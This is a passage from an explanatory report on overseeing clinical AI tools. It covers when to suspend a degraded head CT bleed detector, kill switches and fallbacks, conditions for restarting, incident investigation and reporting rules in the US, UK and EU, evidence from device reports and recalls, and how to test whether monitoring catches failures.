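At 46%, radiologists would miss about 4.8 bleeds per 100 with the tool on, slightly fewer than the 5 they would miss without it. One alarm is therefore not quite enough to justify suspension. A second, independent alarm raises the chance to 93% and the expected misses to 6.7, and the hospital should then suspend the tool. The step from one alarm to the next is easiest to calculate in odds:

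new odds = old odds × (80% ÷ 5%) = old odds × 16

The odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 0.84 to 1, then to 13.5 to 1.

The second alarm must come from different evidence. Two control charts based on the same scans can both give a false alarm in the same unlucky week, and if the second always sounds with the first, the chance stays at 46%. The hospital could instead have a radiologist check a fresh set of scans.

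The probability of degradation before an alarm matters just as much. If a scanner update last week had raised it to 30%, a single alarm would bring it to 87%. An alarm can therefore justify suspending the system after a known change, even if the same alarm would justify only an investigation when nothing is known to have changed.

The hospital could also keep the tool on and have a second radiologist re-read every unflagged scan. Suppose this cuts the misses to 2 per 100 with a sound tool and 4 with a degraded one. After one alarm, the expected misses would be about 2.9 per 100, far fewer than with the tool simply on or off. The re-reads would take about seven hours of a radiologist's time a week, and would also show whether the tool was missing more than usual. If the department can spare the time, extra review is probably the best response to a first alarm.

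### How severity, reversibility and delay change the choice

The threshold of 50% comes from a more general rule. The hospital should suspend the tool when the probability of degradation exceeds

harm of a mistaken suspension ÷ (harm of a mistaken suspension + harm of leaving a degraded tool on)

In the example, each mistake costs 2 extra misses per 100 bleeds. Other circumstances give different thresholds:

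| Circumstances | Suspend if the probability exceeds | After one alarm (46%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 ÷ (2 + 2) = 50% | Keep on |
| Radiologists miss 11 bleeds per 100 with a degraded tool | 2 ÷ (2 + 6) = 25% | Suspend |
| Radiologists miss 6 per 100 without the tool | 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75% | Keep on |
| A mistaken suspension lasts three weeks; staff could stop a degraded tool after one | (2 × 3) ÷ (2 × 3 + 2 × 1) = 75% | Keep on |
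| A mistaken suspension lasts one week; the next chance to stop a degraded tool is in three | (2 × 1) ÷ (2 × 1 + 2 × 3) = 25% | Suspend |

Severity also depends on how serious the misses are, not just how many there are. If a degraded tool led radiologists to miss large bleeds, and the hospital counted each extra miss as three ordinary ones, the threshold would again be 25%.

The last two rows show why the speed of decisions matters. If only a committee that meets monthly can lift a suspension, staff have good reason to hesitate to suspend a system. A hospital that wants them to act early should make mistaken suspensions quick to reverse.

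The 7 is the least certain number in the calculation, because a hospital can only guess how badly radiologists would do with a degraded tool. It can estimate the 5 and the 3 by auditing the tool first with its results hidden and then live. Real degradation can be modest. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive care records from 2008–2010, on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. Whether that would justify suspending the model depends on how many of the 11 sepsis cases doctors would have recognised without it.

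### Michigan switches off a sepsis alert

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital stopped the alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns of sepsis. According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was producing spurious alerts. The hospital's clinical AI committee made the decision three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 admission, after nurses had complained about too many alerts.

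Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the numbers supported the nurses. They compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case in four health systems, including Michigan's:

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

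The nurses were right about the burden of alerts, but the study did not measure the model's accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues add that even correct alerts could disrupt care when staff were overstretched, and that the usual response to an alert was designed for bacterial sepsis. The committee therefore had a reason to act without first proving that the model had become less accurate.

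Later evidence suggests that patients lost little when the hospital turned off the alerts. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. If a tool prevents no missed cases even when it is working as designed, suspending it by mistake does no harm, and the threshold for suspending it falls to zero. Neither of the 2021 papers reports how patients fared without the alerts, or whether the hospital turned them back on.

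*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) notes that much has been written about the theory of governing clinical AI, but that reports of governance in practice are still rare.

### Fixed triggers or case-by-case judgement

Gaube and colleagues distinguish interventions that a policy sets in advance from those that overseers choose at the time. Several medical guides favour fixed triggers. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a paper on women's reproductive health, would suspend a system whenever required inputs are missing or performance falls outside preset limits.

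A fixed trigger lets a hospital act quickly, and it is harder to argue away when a department has come to depend on the tool. But it covers only the problems someone foresaw. A hospital writing its triggers in 2019 would probably not have planned for a pandemic, and at Michigan the nurses' complaints and the committee's judgement led to the intervention. Following a trigger can also be the wrong choice on a given day. If the head CT tool crosses its limit when half the radiologists are ill, suspending it could do more harm than leaving it on with extra review.

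Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a graded response that runs entirely on fixed rules. Their program retrains a model only if a detector has signalled drift, enough correct answers are available and performance has measurably fallen. If it suspects drift but cannot retrain safely, it alerts a person. A retrained model must pass a two-stage trial, and the program restores the old one if it fails. The score is

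correct predictions − cost of retraining − cost of alerts − cost of rollbacks

The graded policy sometimes did worse than simpler ones, although the researchers had expected it to do at least as well everywhere. Across 13 non-medical data streams, frequent retraining worked best when the penalty for retraining was low. When the penalty was higher, the graded policy beat three simpler policies at once on four streams, but only within a limited range of penalties. On a stream with deliberately corrupted data, the graded policy rolled back as intended but still scored lower than policies that simply retrained. When the penalty for retraining was no more than that for one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams.

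These results are a reason not to assume that more elaborate rules work better, but they give little support for dropping the trial stage in a hospital, where retraining requires expert review that costs far more than one wrong prediction, and where a wrong prediction can kill a patient.

A sensible compromise is to suspend a tool by default when it crosses a stop threshold. Staff with the authority to suspend it could do so earlier. Keeping it on after it crosses the threshold would require a written reason, two signatures and an expiry date.

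### What reactors and aircraft can teach hospitals

Nuclear plants combine fixed limits with deadlines. A US reactor's licence lists the equipment that must work while the reactor runs, what operators must do if it fails, and how long they have. If an emergency diesel generator fails, a typical plant has 72 hours to repair it. If the operators miss the deadline, they must shut down the reactor, even if nothing else has gone wrong.

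The example hospital's monitoring plan uses this idea. After 16 missed bleeds in a month, staff have a week to find the cause before they must suspend the flags. The deadline gives them time to investigate a possible false alarm without leaving the tool in use through months of investigation.

Aircraft engineers use *run-time assurance* for software that is too complex to verify fully. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex design, in which a complex controller is normally in control while a monitor checks whether the system is about to breach a safety limit. If so, a switch passes control to a simpler backup that engineers have verified. The Boeing 777 uses a similar scheme, according to *Certified Control* (2021). Its main controller is highly optimised, and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits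 of that simpler design.

This works only if the safeguards are more trustworthy than the software they protect against. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) says that engineers need stronger assurance for the monitor, switch and backup than for the complex function, and notes that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves built with machine learning. Graham and colleagues' filter for unusual head CTs has this problem because it is made of neural networks.

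A backup also has to fail in different ways from the main system. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for using AI agents in engineering, reports that the main shared-failure concern in digital nuclear controls is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. Likewise, a second server running the same bleed detector would help in a power cut but miss the same bleeds.

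Automated insulin delivery comes closest to the aviation model. If the pump loses the sensor's signal, most systems return to an insulin rate the patient and doctor set beforehand.

The analogy often fails elsewhere because medicine may have no simple safe state. The 777's backup can still fly the aircraft, but a hospital that switches off its bleed detector must still find bleeds, and its backup is a radiologist who may be tired or have 20 other scans to read. A hospital that switched off a sepsis model could return to older rules based on signs such as temperature and heart rate. But Wong and colleagues note that sepsis warning systems had not been shown to reliably improve outcomes, so the hospital would be replacing one unproven method with another.

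Hospitals also cannot tell in time when the most important limit has been crossed. An aircraft's instruments show immediately that it is flying too slowly, but a hospital may learn of a missed bleed days later. Automatic switching therefore suits faults that software can detect at once, such as missing slices or an unapproved scanner version. The nuclear model of a limit with a deadline is a better fit for a fall in accuracy.

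### Switching off and working without the tool

Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that Parkview Health and other US health systems now design the off switch before a tool launches. For head CT, the switch has to do more than stop the software. If the server merely went quiet, old flags would stay on the worklist and new scans would look normal. When the on-call radiologist presses the switch, the system should

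- remove the existing flags and restore the ordinary order of the list
- mark every new scan as not analysed
- tell the emergency department and the clinical safety officer
- keep analysing scans out of clinicians' sight, unless the software itself is a danger to other systems

The hidden results will help the hospital decide when to restart. Staff must also be able to use the switch without help from the vendor, whose helpline may be closed at 3 a.m. If the system acts by itself, switching it off should also stop any actions still in progress. For example, a hospital that suspended an AI prescription service would need to contact pharmacies about renewals they had not yet dispensed.

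The fallback needs as much planning as the switch. Suppose six scans are waiting at night, each takes ten minutes to read, and only the last one shows a bleed. Without a flag, the radiologist would report the bleed after an hour instead of ten minutes, and an hour is the longest wait the hospital allows. The fallback might be to call in a second radiologist whenever six scans are waiting, and to have radiographers phone the radiologist about any bleed they notice.

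The department should rehearse this plan before needing it. Twice a year, it could turn off the flags for four hours, with an extra radiologist on hand in case the list grows too long. One of the two rehearsals would be at night. Staff would record how long patients with bleeds waited and what went wrong, such as an out-of-date phone number. Rehearsals also give radiologists practice at working without the tool, which may help preserve their skills.

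### Conditions for restarting

A quiet month is weak evidence that a suspended tool has recovered. In the worked example, two alarms raised the chance of degradation to 93%. A check that raises no alarm multiplies the odds by 20% ÷ 95%, or about 0.21, so if nobody had repaired anything, the chance would fall like this:

| Checks without an alarm | Chance that the tool is still degraded |
|---|---|
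| 0 | 93% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 11% |

One good result would not bring the chance below 50%, even though one more alarm was enough to justify the suspension. Finding and fixing the cause is much stronger evidence than waiting. Sadeghian and colleagues make a similar distinction in their program, which normally waits until the data are clean again before retraining after a rollback caused by corrupted data. In a follow-up test, this rule allowed the program to start adapting again, while a version with one fixed waiting period did not.

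*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends revalidation before reactivation where a change warrants it, with a named approver and a plan for rolling back the update. For the head CT tool, the hospital might require that

- someone has found the cause and either fixed it or excluded the affected patients
- the repaired version flags most of the bleeds that the faulty one missed
- its sensitivity on the hospital's current scanners is at least 85%, allowing for chance
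- a person who did not work on the repair approves the restart

The sensitivity condition can take a long time to meet. If the tool flagged 270 of 300 bleeds, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 93%, just enough to pass. But the hospital sees 100 bleeds a month, so after a scanner update it would need three months to collect 300. It could shorten the wait by using scans from other hospitals with the same scanner and software. It could also restart the tool earlier, have a second radiologist re-read the unflagged scans, and end this review once it had enough cases.

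### Telling clinicians and patients

Clinicians need to know about a suspension before they next rely on the tool. A notice on the worklist should give the time the tool stopped, what to do instead and which earlier results are in doubt. Emergency doctors need the same information. When the tool returns, staff need to know what has changed. Otherwise, they may distrust a repaired tool or trust it for patients the hospital has excluded from its use.

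Suspending a faulty tool doesn't help patients whose scans it has already processed. If the fault in the worked example lasted a month, radiologists would have missed about seven bleeds, four more than with a sound tool. Finding them would require re-reading about 875 unflagged scans, which would take roughly 29 hours. The search would be much shorter if the fault affected only one scanner, or only patients with previous brain surgery.

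The hospital should contact anyone whose diagnosis or treatment may need to change, explain what happened and offer care. In England, care providers have a legal duty to tell patients about certain safety incidents and to apologise. It is less clear whether to tell the hundreds of patients whose second reading was normal. A letter might frighten people who were not harmed, but if the hospital said nothing and the fault later became public, it could appear to have hidden the problem. A reasonable compromise is to publish a notice and answer questions from anyone scanned during that period.

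Errors that an AI tool puts in written records can keep causing harm after the hospital stops using the tool. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that a London patient was invited to diabetic screening because an AI-generated summary falsely recorded diabetes and suspected heart disease. The summary, from Anima Health's tool Annie, also included a made-up hospital address. The patient realised something was wrong only after seeing the notes. Switching off Annie would not have removed the false diagnoses, so staff also have to find and correct each affected record and tell any clinic or hospital that received a copy.

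## Reporting and investigating incidents

Suppose a man of 68 has a head CT after a fall. The AI tool does not flag the scan, the radiologist reports it as normal, and the man goes home. Two days later he collapses, and a second scan shows a large bleed. A senior radiologist reviews the first scan and sees a thin bleed. The department will probably record this as a finding the radiologist missed. Unless someone checks the tool's output, nobody will learn that the tool missed the bleed too, or ask whether the lack of a flag reassured the radiologist.

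### What counts as an incident

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system, or the way people used it, harmed a patient or may have contributed to harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have harmed a patient but did not, because someone caught the error or the patient was lucky. If the radiologist had seen the thin bleed and admitted the man, the missing flag would have been a near miss.

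The example tool misses ten bleeds a month even when it works as designed, so one miss does not prove a fault. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the same point about risk scores in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease and the patient doesn't have it, nobody can tell from that case whether the model failed. Only a calibration check across many patients can show whether it did, and a form for reporting single cases has no place for the result. The hospital should therefore also log any pattern that crosses a monitoring threshold, such as 16 missed bleeds in a month, even if each case looks ordinary.

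Near misses are worth reporting because they can reveal a fault before it injures anyone. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a review of 1,469 patient visits at 16 Kenyan clinics where a language model advised clinicians. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients reported no serious adverse events related to the system. A scheme that collected only reports of serious injuries could have received none, even though there was a lot of bad advice to learn from.

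### Why many incidents go unrecognised

A missed finding looks the same whether or not an AI tool was involved, and when a tool fails to flag something, clinicians have no alert to remember. The logs may also lack the details investigators need. A server might record that it sent a flag at 3:12 a.m., but not that the radiologist had opened the scan at 3:10 and never saw the flag. A hospital that uses an AI scribe may keep the signed note but delete the AI's draft.

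ECRI, a US patient-safety non-profit, asked 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading. About 31% had, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. The sample is small and provides little evidence of how often AI errs, but the proportion who were unsure is notable because most respondents had jobs that involve knowing about such errors.

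Staff also don't report many of the problems they recognise. Babic and colleagues give the example of a triage tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. Nobody files a report, because poor usefulness doesn't look like a malfunction. Under-reporting is older than AI. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospital reporting systems had captured only 14% of the harm events in a sample of Medicare patients.

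These losses multiply. Suppose that radiologists at the example hospital miss 36 bleeds a year with the tool in use. Colleagues later discover 18 of them, someone checks the tool's output in 6, and staff file a report on 3. If the hospital then added the tool's output to every missed-bleed review automatically, staff who still reported half of the cases they checked would file 9. Reports would triple although the tool was no worse. (The numbers are invented.)

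### Investigating one case

Investigators have to save the evidence before routine deletion or a software update destroys it. For the man's scan, they need

- the images as they reached the AI server, which may differ from those in the archive
- the tool's score, threshold and version, and the scanner's software version
- the times at which the scan arrived, the result appeared and the radiologist opened the images
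- the worklist as the radiologist saw it, and the number of scans waiting
- the radiologist's own account, taken within a day or two

The vendor must save its logs too. Under both the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and its AI Act, a manufacturer must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes.

Next, the investigators run the saved images through the same version of the tool. If it again gives no flag, they have reproduced the miss and can look for its cause. If it now gives a flag, the original flag may have been lost on the way to the worklist, or some images may have arrived late. A language model can produce different text each time, so one run without the error proves little. Investigators could run the case 20 times and count how often the error returns, provided the vendor still has the old version.

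They then change one thing at a time. Here is what they might find:

| Possible cause | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Were the images unusual for this tool? | A scanner update eight days earlier had softened them |
| Model | Does the tool miss the bleed again? | Yes, with a score of 8%; with the old image settings it scores 41% and flags the scan |
| Interface | What did the radiologist see? | A green tick beside every unflagged scan |
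| Workflow | Did the planned safeguards work? | Nobody had announced the update, so nobody checked the first 200 scans |
| Staffing | Was there time to read carefully? | One radiologist had 19 scans waiting |

Several of these causes may be real at once, so fixing one may leave others in place. Retraining the model, for example, would not remove the green tick or stop the unannounced updates. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend tracing an event through five stages: a weakness upstream, the AI's behaviour, the response of users and workflow, the effect on a decision, and harm. Their scheme is untested, but it encourages investigators to look for the point where someone could have stopped the error.

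Investigators can misjudge the radiologist because the bleed is easy to find once they know about it. A fairer test is to mix the scan with 50 others and give the set to several radiologists without telling them why. If most of them miss the bleed, it was hard to see. The hospital probably can't determine whether the green tick swayed this radiologist, but it could learn whether ticks sway radiologists in general by showing a larger set of scans with thin bleeds to some readers with the tick and to others without it.

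Once the cause is known, the hospital can look for other affected patients. If the affected scanner does 250 head CTs a month, the tool would have left about 150 scans unflagged in the three weeks after the update. A radiologist could re-read them in five hours, starting with patients on blood thinners. The vendor should warn other hospitals with the same scanner. The hazard log also needs correcting, because its "very low" likelihood rating depended on a check that nobody did.

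### Where to report, and by when

A hospital may have to report before it knows the cause. These are the main routes:

| Route | Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recur | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm to public health |
| FDA device reports | Hospital | Deaths, to the FDA and the manufacturer; serious injuries, to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
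| Device vigilance in Great Britain | Manufacturer | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| UK Yellow Card scheme | Clinicians, patients and carers | Any suspected problem with a device, including software | None; voluntary |
| EU device vigilance (MDR) | Manufacturer | Serious incidents | 15, 10 or 2 days, as in Great Britain |
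| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | For medical devices, only breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days in general |

In the United States, the hospital would have to report the man's injury to the manufacturer if the tool may have contributed to it. The FDA counts user error as a possible contribution, so the radiologist's mistake would not remove this duty. The agency also runs MedSun, a network of more than 300 clinical facilities that report device problems (FDA, 2026). In Britain, hospital staff can report through the Yellow Card scheme, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency runs. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own routes for reports from health services.

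The EU Medical Device Regulation defines a serious incident broadly enough to include events that indirectly led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health. Missed diagnoses and near misses can therefore qualify. But the definition also requires a malfunction, a decline in performance, inadequate information or a similar fault. A manufacturer could argue that one missed bleed is not a fault in a tool with a stated sensitivity of 90%. The regulation partly addresses this problem by also requiring manufacturers to report a rise in non-serious incidents.

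Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the general deadlines for reporting serious incidents under Article 73 of the AI Act as 15 days, 10 for a death, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act as adopted in 2024 has a narrower rule for medical devices, because manufacturers already report injuries under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). A tool that unlawfully disadvantaged one ethnic group might need a report under Article 73, while a missed bleed would be reported under the MDR.

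The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced* gives August 2, 2028 as the agreed date for the Act to start applying to AI covered by product-safety laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also allows the European Commission to limit AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection. For now, hospitals in the EU should build their procedures around the MDR.

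### What the reports and recalls show

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports in MAUDE, the FDA's device report database, to 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Their high counts may reflect more users or more diligent reporting by their manufacturers, rather than greater danger.

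The reports often contain too little detail to explain what happened. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked a date, compared with 22% of device reports overall. Some classifications were wrong. Both of the reported deaths involved users of the glucose monitor whose relatives had not blamed the device. In another case, a heart scan analysis by the company HeartFlow missed a problem for which the patient later needed urgent catheterisation. This was classified as an injury, but the company traced the error to a human analyst, not its software.

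Totals also differ between sources. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 events, all from 36 of the 691 devices it covered. A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Many of the others could concern ordinary hardware faults in machines that also contain AI.

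The investigation's main case was TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in its first three years or so on the market, when it had no AI, and one of them described an injury. After the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 more by late 2025. These reports described injuries to at least 10 people, including two strokes after damage to an artery. Two patients have sued. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

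Reports per year rose roughly ninefold, which is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence that AI was the cause. If surgeons also did nine times as many operations with TruDi, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. Reuters does not give the number of operations. Investigators would need that number, the software version used in each case and recordings of what the surgeon saw on the screen.

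An investigation can change the initial account of an incident. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. After reviewing the reports, Medtronic concluded that its device had missed only one event and attributed some of the others to data display. A display that hides an abnormal rhythm is a safety problem even if the algorithm was right. Medtronic declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

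Recalls are firmer evidence, since a company has accepted that something needs correcting, but they are rare. The count of 182 recall events for 60 devices comes from *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). Each pairing of a recall and a device counted as one event, so one fault could appear several times. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 events were unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall.

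*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 43 of 903 AI devices. Of the 31 devices with reported problems of use, such as staff using the software in a way its maker had not expected, 12 were recalled. Their estimated hazard of recall was 3.3 times that of other devices, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.97 to 10.7. The study doesn't establish that the problem reports came before the recalls, so the reports may have been of little use as warnings.

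For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no matching adverse event report in MAUDE and no safety notice in the European database they searched. They may have missed some matches because product names differed. Even so, a hospital that took the lack of reports as proof of safety would often have been wrong.

### ECRI's network and the aviation model

In August 2026 ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports of device problems since 1972, to errors and near misses involving AI. Anyone in health care can report for free and in confidence. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate, share their findings with the person who reported the problem, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a risk. The network accepts reports of suspected errors in products that are not medical devices, such as many AI scribes. The FDA's system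 largely misses these errors. ECRI has not yet published results from the AI reports.

This resembles aviation's best-known reporting scheme. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots and others report to NASA, which removes their names and alerts the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, generally waives penalties for unintentional rule violations that people report within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

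The scheme depends on people who notice what went wrong, trust that a report won't be used against them, and see something change as a result. Clinical AI meets these conditions only in part:

- *Noticing.* The United crew knew how close they had come. A radiologist who misses a bleed along with the tool has no near miss to report.
- *Protection.* US law shields many reports to certified patient safety organisations from use in lawsuits, and ECRI runs one. But ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* (2026) lists a culture of blame among the year's top ten safety concerns.
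- *Lessons that travel.* Pilots everywhere fly the same approach. A fault caused by one hospital's scanner settings may not occur elsewhere, so a useful warning has to include the version and settings.

A hospital can quickly improve the second condition by promising not to discipline staff for honest mistakes they report, and the third by recording technical details automatically. It needs audits and control charts to find errors that staff cannot see, because better forms won't help people notice them.

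### The drug safety model

Drug regulators look for patterns in reports that may mean little one at a time. Even without knowing how many people took a drug, they can check whether one kind of problem makes up an unusually large share of the drug's reports. In *Making AI Safety Routine*, Bhagavathula and Williams (2026) describe the same idea for AI, *algorithmovigilance*, as the systematic monitoring of algorithms for their effects on health, and say that proposals for it have remained largely conceptual.

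Suppose a database holds 10,000 reports about AI imaging tools (the numbers are invented):

| | Missed bleed | Other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product X | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| All other products | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* is

(40 ÷ 200) ÷ (490 ÷ 9,800) = 20% ÷ 5% = 4

Under a common rule in drug safety, a ratio is a signal to investigate if it is at least 2, is based on at least three reports, and is unlikely to be due to chance. Product X, with a ratio of 4, easily meets these criteria. But that ratio is to be expected if X detects bleeds and most of the other products detect fractures. The fair comparison is with other bleed detectors, and there may be too few reports about them.

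The ratio can also stay the same when problems of every kind are more common with a product. If all of X's problems doubled, 80 of its 400 reports would be of missed bleeds, and the ratio would still be 4.

Drug surveillance works because regulators have millions of reports, standard terms for side effects, and products that stay the same for years. Clinical AI has far fewer reports, and two products dominate the reports that Babic and colleagues studied. The FDA's categories of malfunction, injury and death don't distinguish drift from a display fault. Clinical AI products also change. According to an analysis cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received a software-version update. If reports omit the version, problems with a faulty release may be grouped with reports about a sound one.

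Incident reports would be easier to compare if they came with a count of how often each tool was used. Suppose vendor A's tool has 30 reports from 3 million scans, and vendor B's has 10 from 200,000. Vendor B's tool has fewer reports but five times as many per scan. These rates would still be rough, because hospitals differ in the share of errors they report.

Uses of AI software should be easier to count than doses of a drug, because a server can log every scan it analyses, whereas a regulator can't see whether a patient swallowed a tablet. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report quarterly on changes in training data and conditions of use. Regulators could also require those reports to include the number of analyses by software version, at little cost to manufacturers.

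## Testing whether the oversight works and what it costs

A monitoring dashboard may show no alarms because the AI tool is working or because the monitoring misses its failures. Suppose, as in the suspension example, that the head CT tool has degraded in 5% of months and that the monitoring raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. A month without an alarm lowers the chance that the tool has degraded from 5% to about 1% if the monitoring detects 80% of failures, but only to 4.7% if it detects 10%.

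*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes how UW Health in Wisconsin monitored an AI scribe. A dashboard showed usage, patient consent and time spent on notes, and a language model extracted diagnosis codes from the notes. After a template change, the accuracy of diagnosis coding fell from 79% to 35%, according to Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*. A simpler dashboard could have missed this failure, because usage and writing time could have looked normal throughout. After UW Health found the failure, staff redesigned the template and retrained clinicians.

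*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 79% of US hospitals using predictive AI reported evaluating or monitoring at least some models after launch, while 18% didn't know. These answers do not show whether the checks would catch a failure.

### Measuring the oversight

| Measure | Definition | Example |
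|---|---|---|
| Share of known errors caught | Planted or simulated errors that someone or something detects ÷ all such errors | 60 of 100 |
| Detection time | From the start of a failure until someone recognises it | 5 weeks |
| Response time | From recognition until a change protects patients | 1 week |
| False alarms | Alarms per month when the tool is working as expected | 0.04, or one every two years |
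| Patients exposed | Patients whose scans the faulty tool handled before the change | About 1,500 |

The last measure combines the two delays:

patients exposed = patients per month × (detection time + response time, in months)

If a fault made the head CT tool miss 10 more bleeds a month, radiologists would also miss about four of them. This estimate comes from the suspension example, in which radiologists missed 3 of every 100 bleeds with a properly working tool and 7 with a degraded one.

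| | Fixed after six weeks | Fixed after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Scans exposed | About 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Extra bleeds missed by the tool | About 15 | 60 |
| Extra bleeds that radiologists also miss | About 6 | 24 |

Radiologists do not prevent all the harm by catching what the AI missed, because an unflagged scan may wait longer before anyone reads it. Measuring the delay before an alarm separately from the delay before someone responds also shows what to fix. If an alarm arrives after four weeks and nobody opens the email for another five months, a more sensitive control chart will do little to shorten the total delay.

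### Tests on stored data

To replay a past failure, the hospital needs the scans, AI outputs and final diagnoses from before and during it. Someone outside the monitoring team establishes when the fault began. The monitoring team then feeds the records into the current monitoring system in their original order and notes when it raises an alarm. If a diagnosis arrived three weeks after the scan, the system must receive it three weeks after the scan in the replay too.

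A team that sets its control limits using one failure will probably detect that same failure in a replay, so it should test the limits on failures it didn't use to set them. The team also needs the old records, which won't be available if the platform deletes its data after 30 days, as FAMOS did.

Most hospitals will have few past failures to replay, but they can simulate more. The team starts with a year of records from a period when the tool worked normally. To simulate a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, a program picks a random date and erases one in nine of the correct flags after it. The team records how long the monitoring takes to raise an alarm, then repeats the test 1,000 times, with a new random date each time. The team also runs the test without erasing any flags to measure how often false alarms occur.

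With the example hospital's threshold of 16 missed bleeds a month, the chance of an alarm in the first month depends on when the fault starts. It is 87% if the fault starts on the first day of the month, but only about 43% if it starts halfway through, because the first two weeks were normal. For a fault that starts halfway through, the chance of an alarm by the end of the following month, six weeks after the fault began, is about 93%.

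Real faults are rarely this simple, so the program should also erase flags gradually, only from one scanner, or only for thin bleeds. To test the image checks, the team would have to blur or darken the scans and run the tool on them again.

### Planting known errors

Stored data can test the software, but not whether a radiologist notices a wrong output. For that, the hospital can set up a separate review list:

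1. An expert chooses old scans with confirmed diagnoses and removes the patients' identities.
2. The expert attaches a wrong AI output to some scans and a correct one to the rest.
3. Radiologists who have agreed to take part read the scans on their usual screens, without knowing which outputs are wrong.
4. The software records what they accept and reject, and stops any report from leaving the test system.
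5. The radiologists see the answers and discuss the errors they missed.

The test needs correct outputs as well as planted errors, because otherwise a radiologist who rejected everything would score 100%. If the department catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 50% to 70%.

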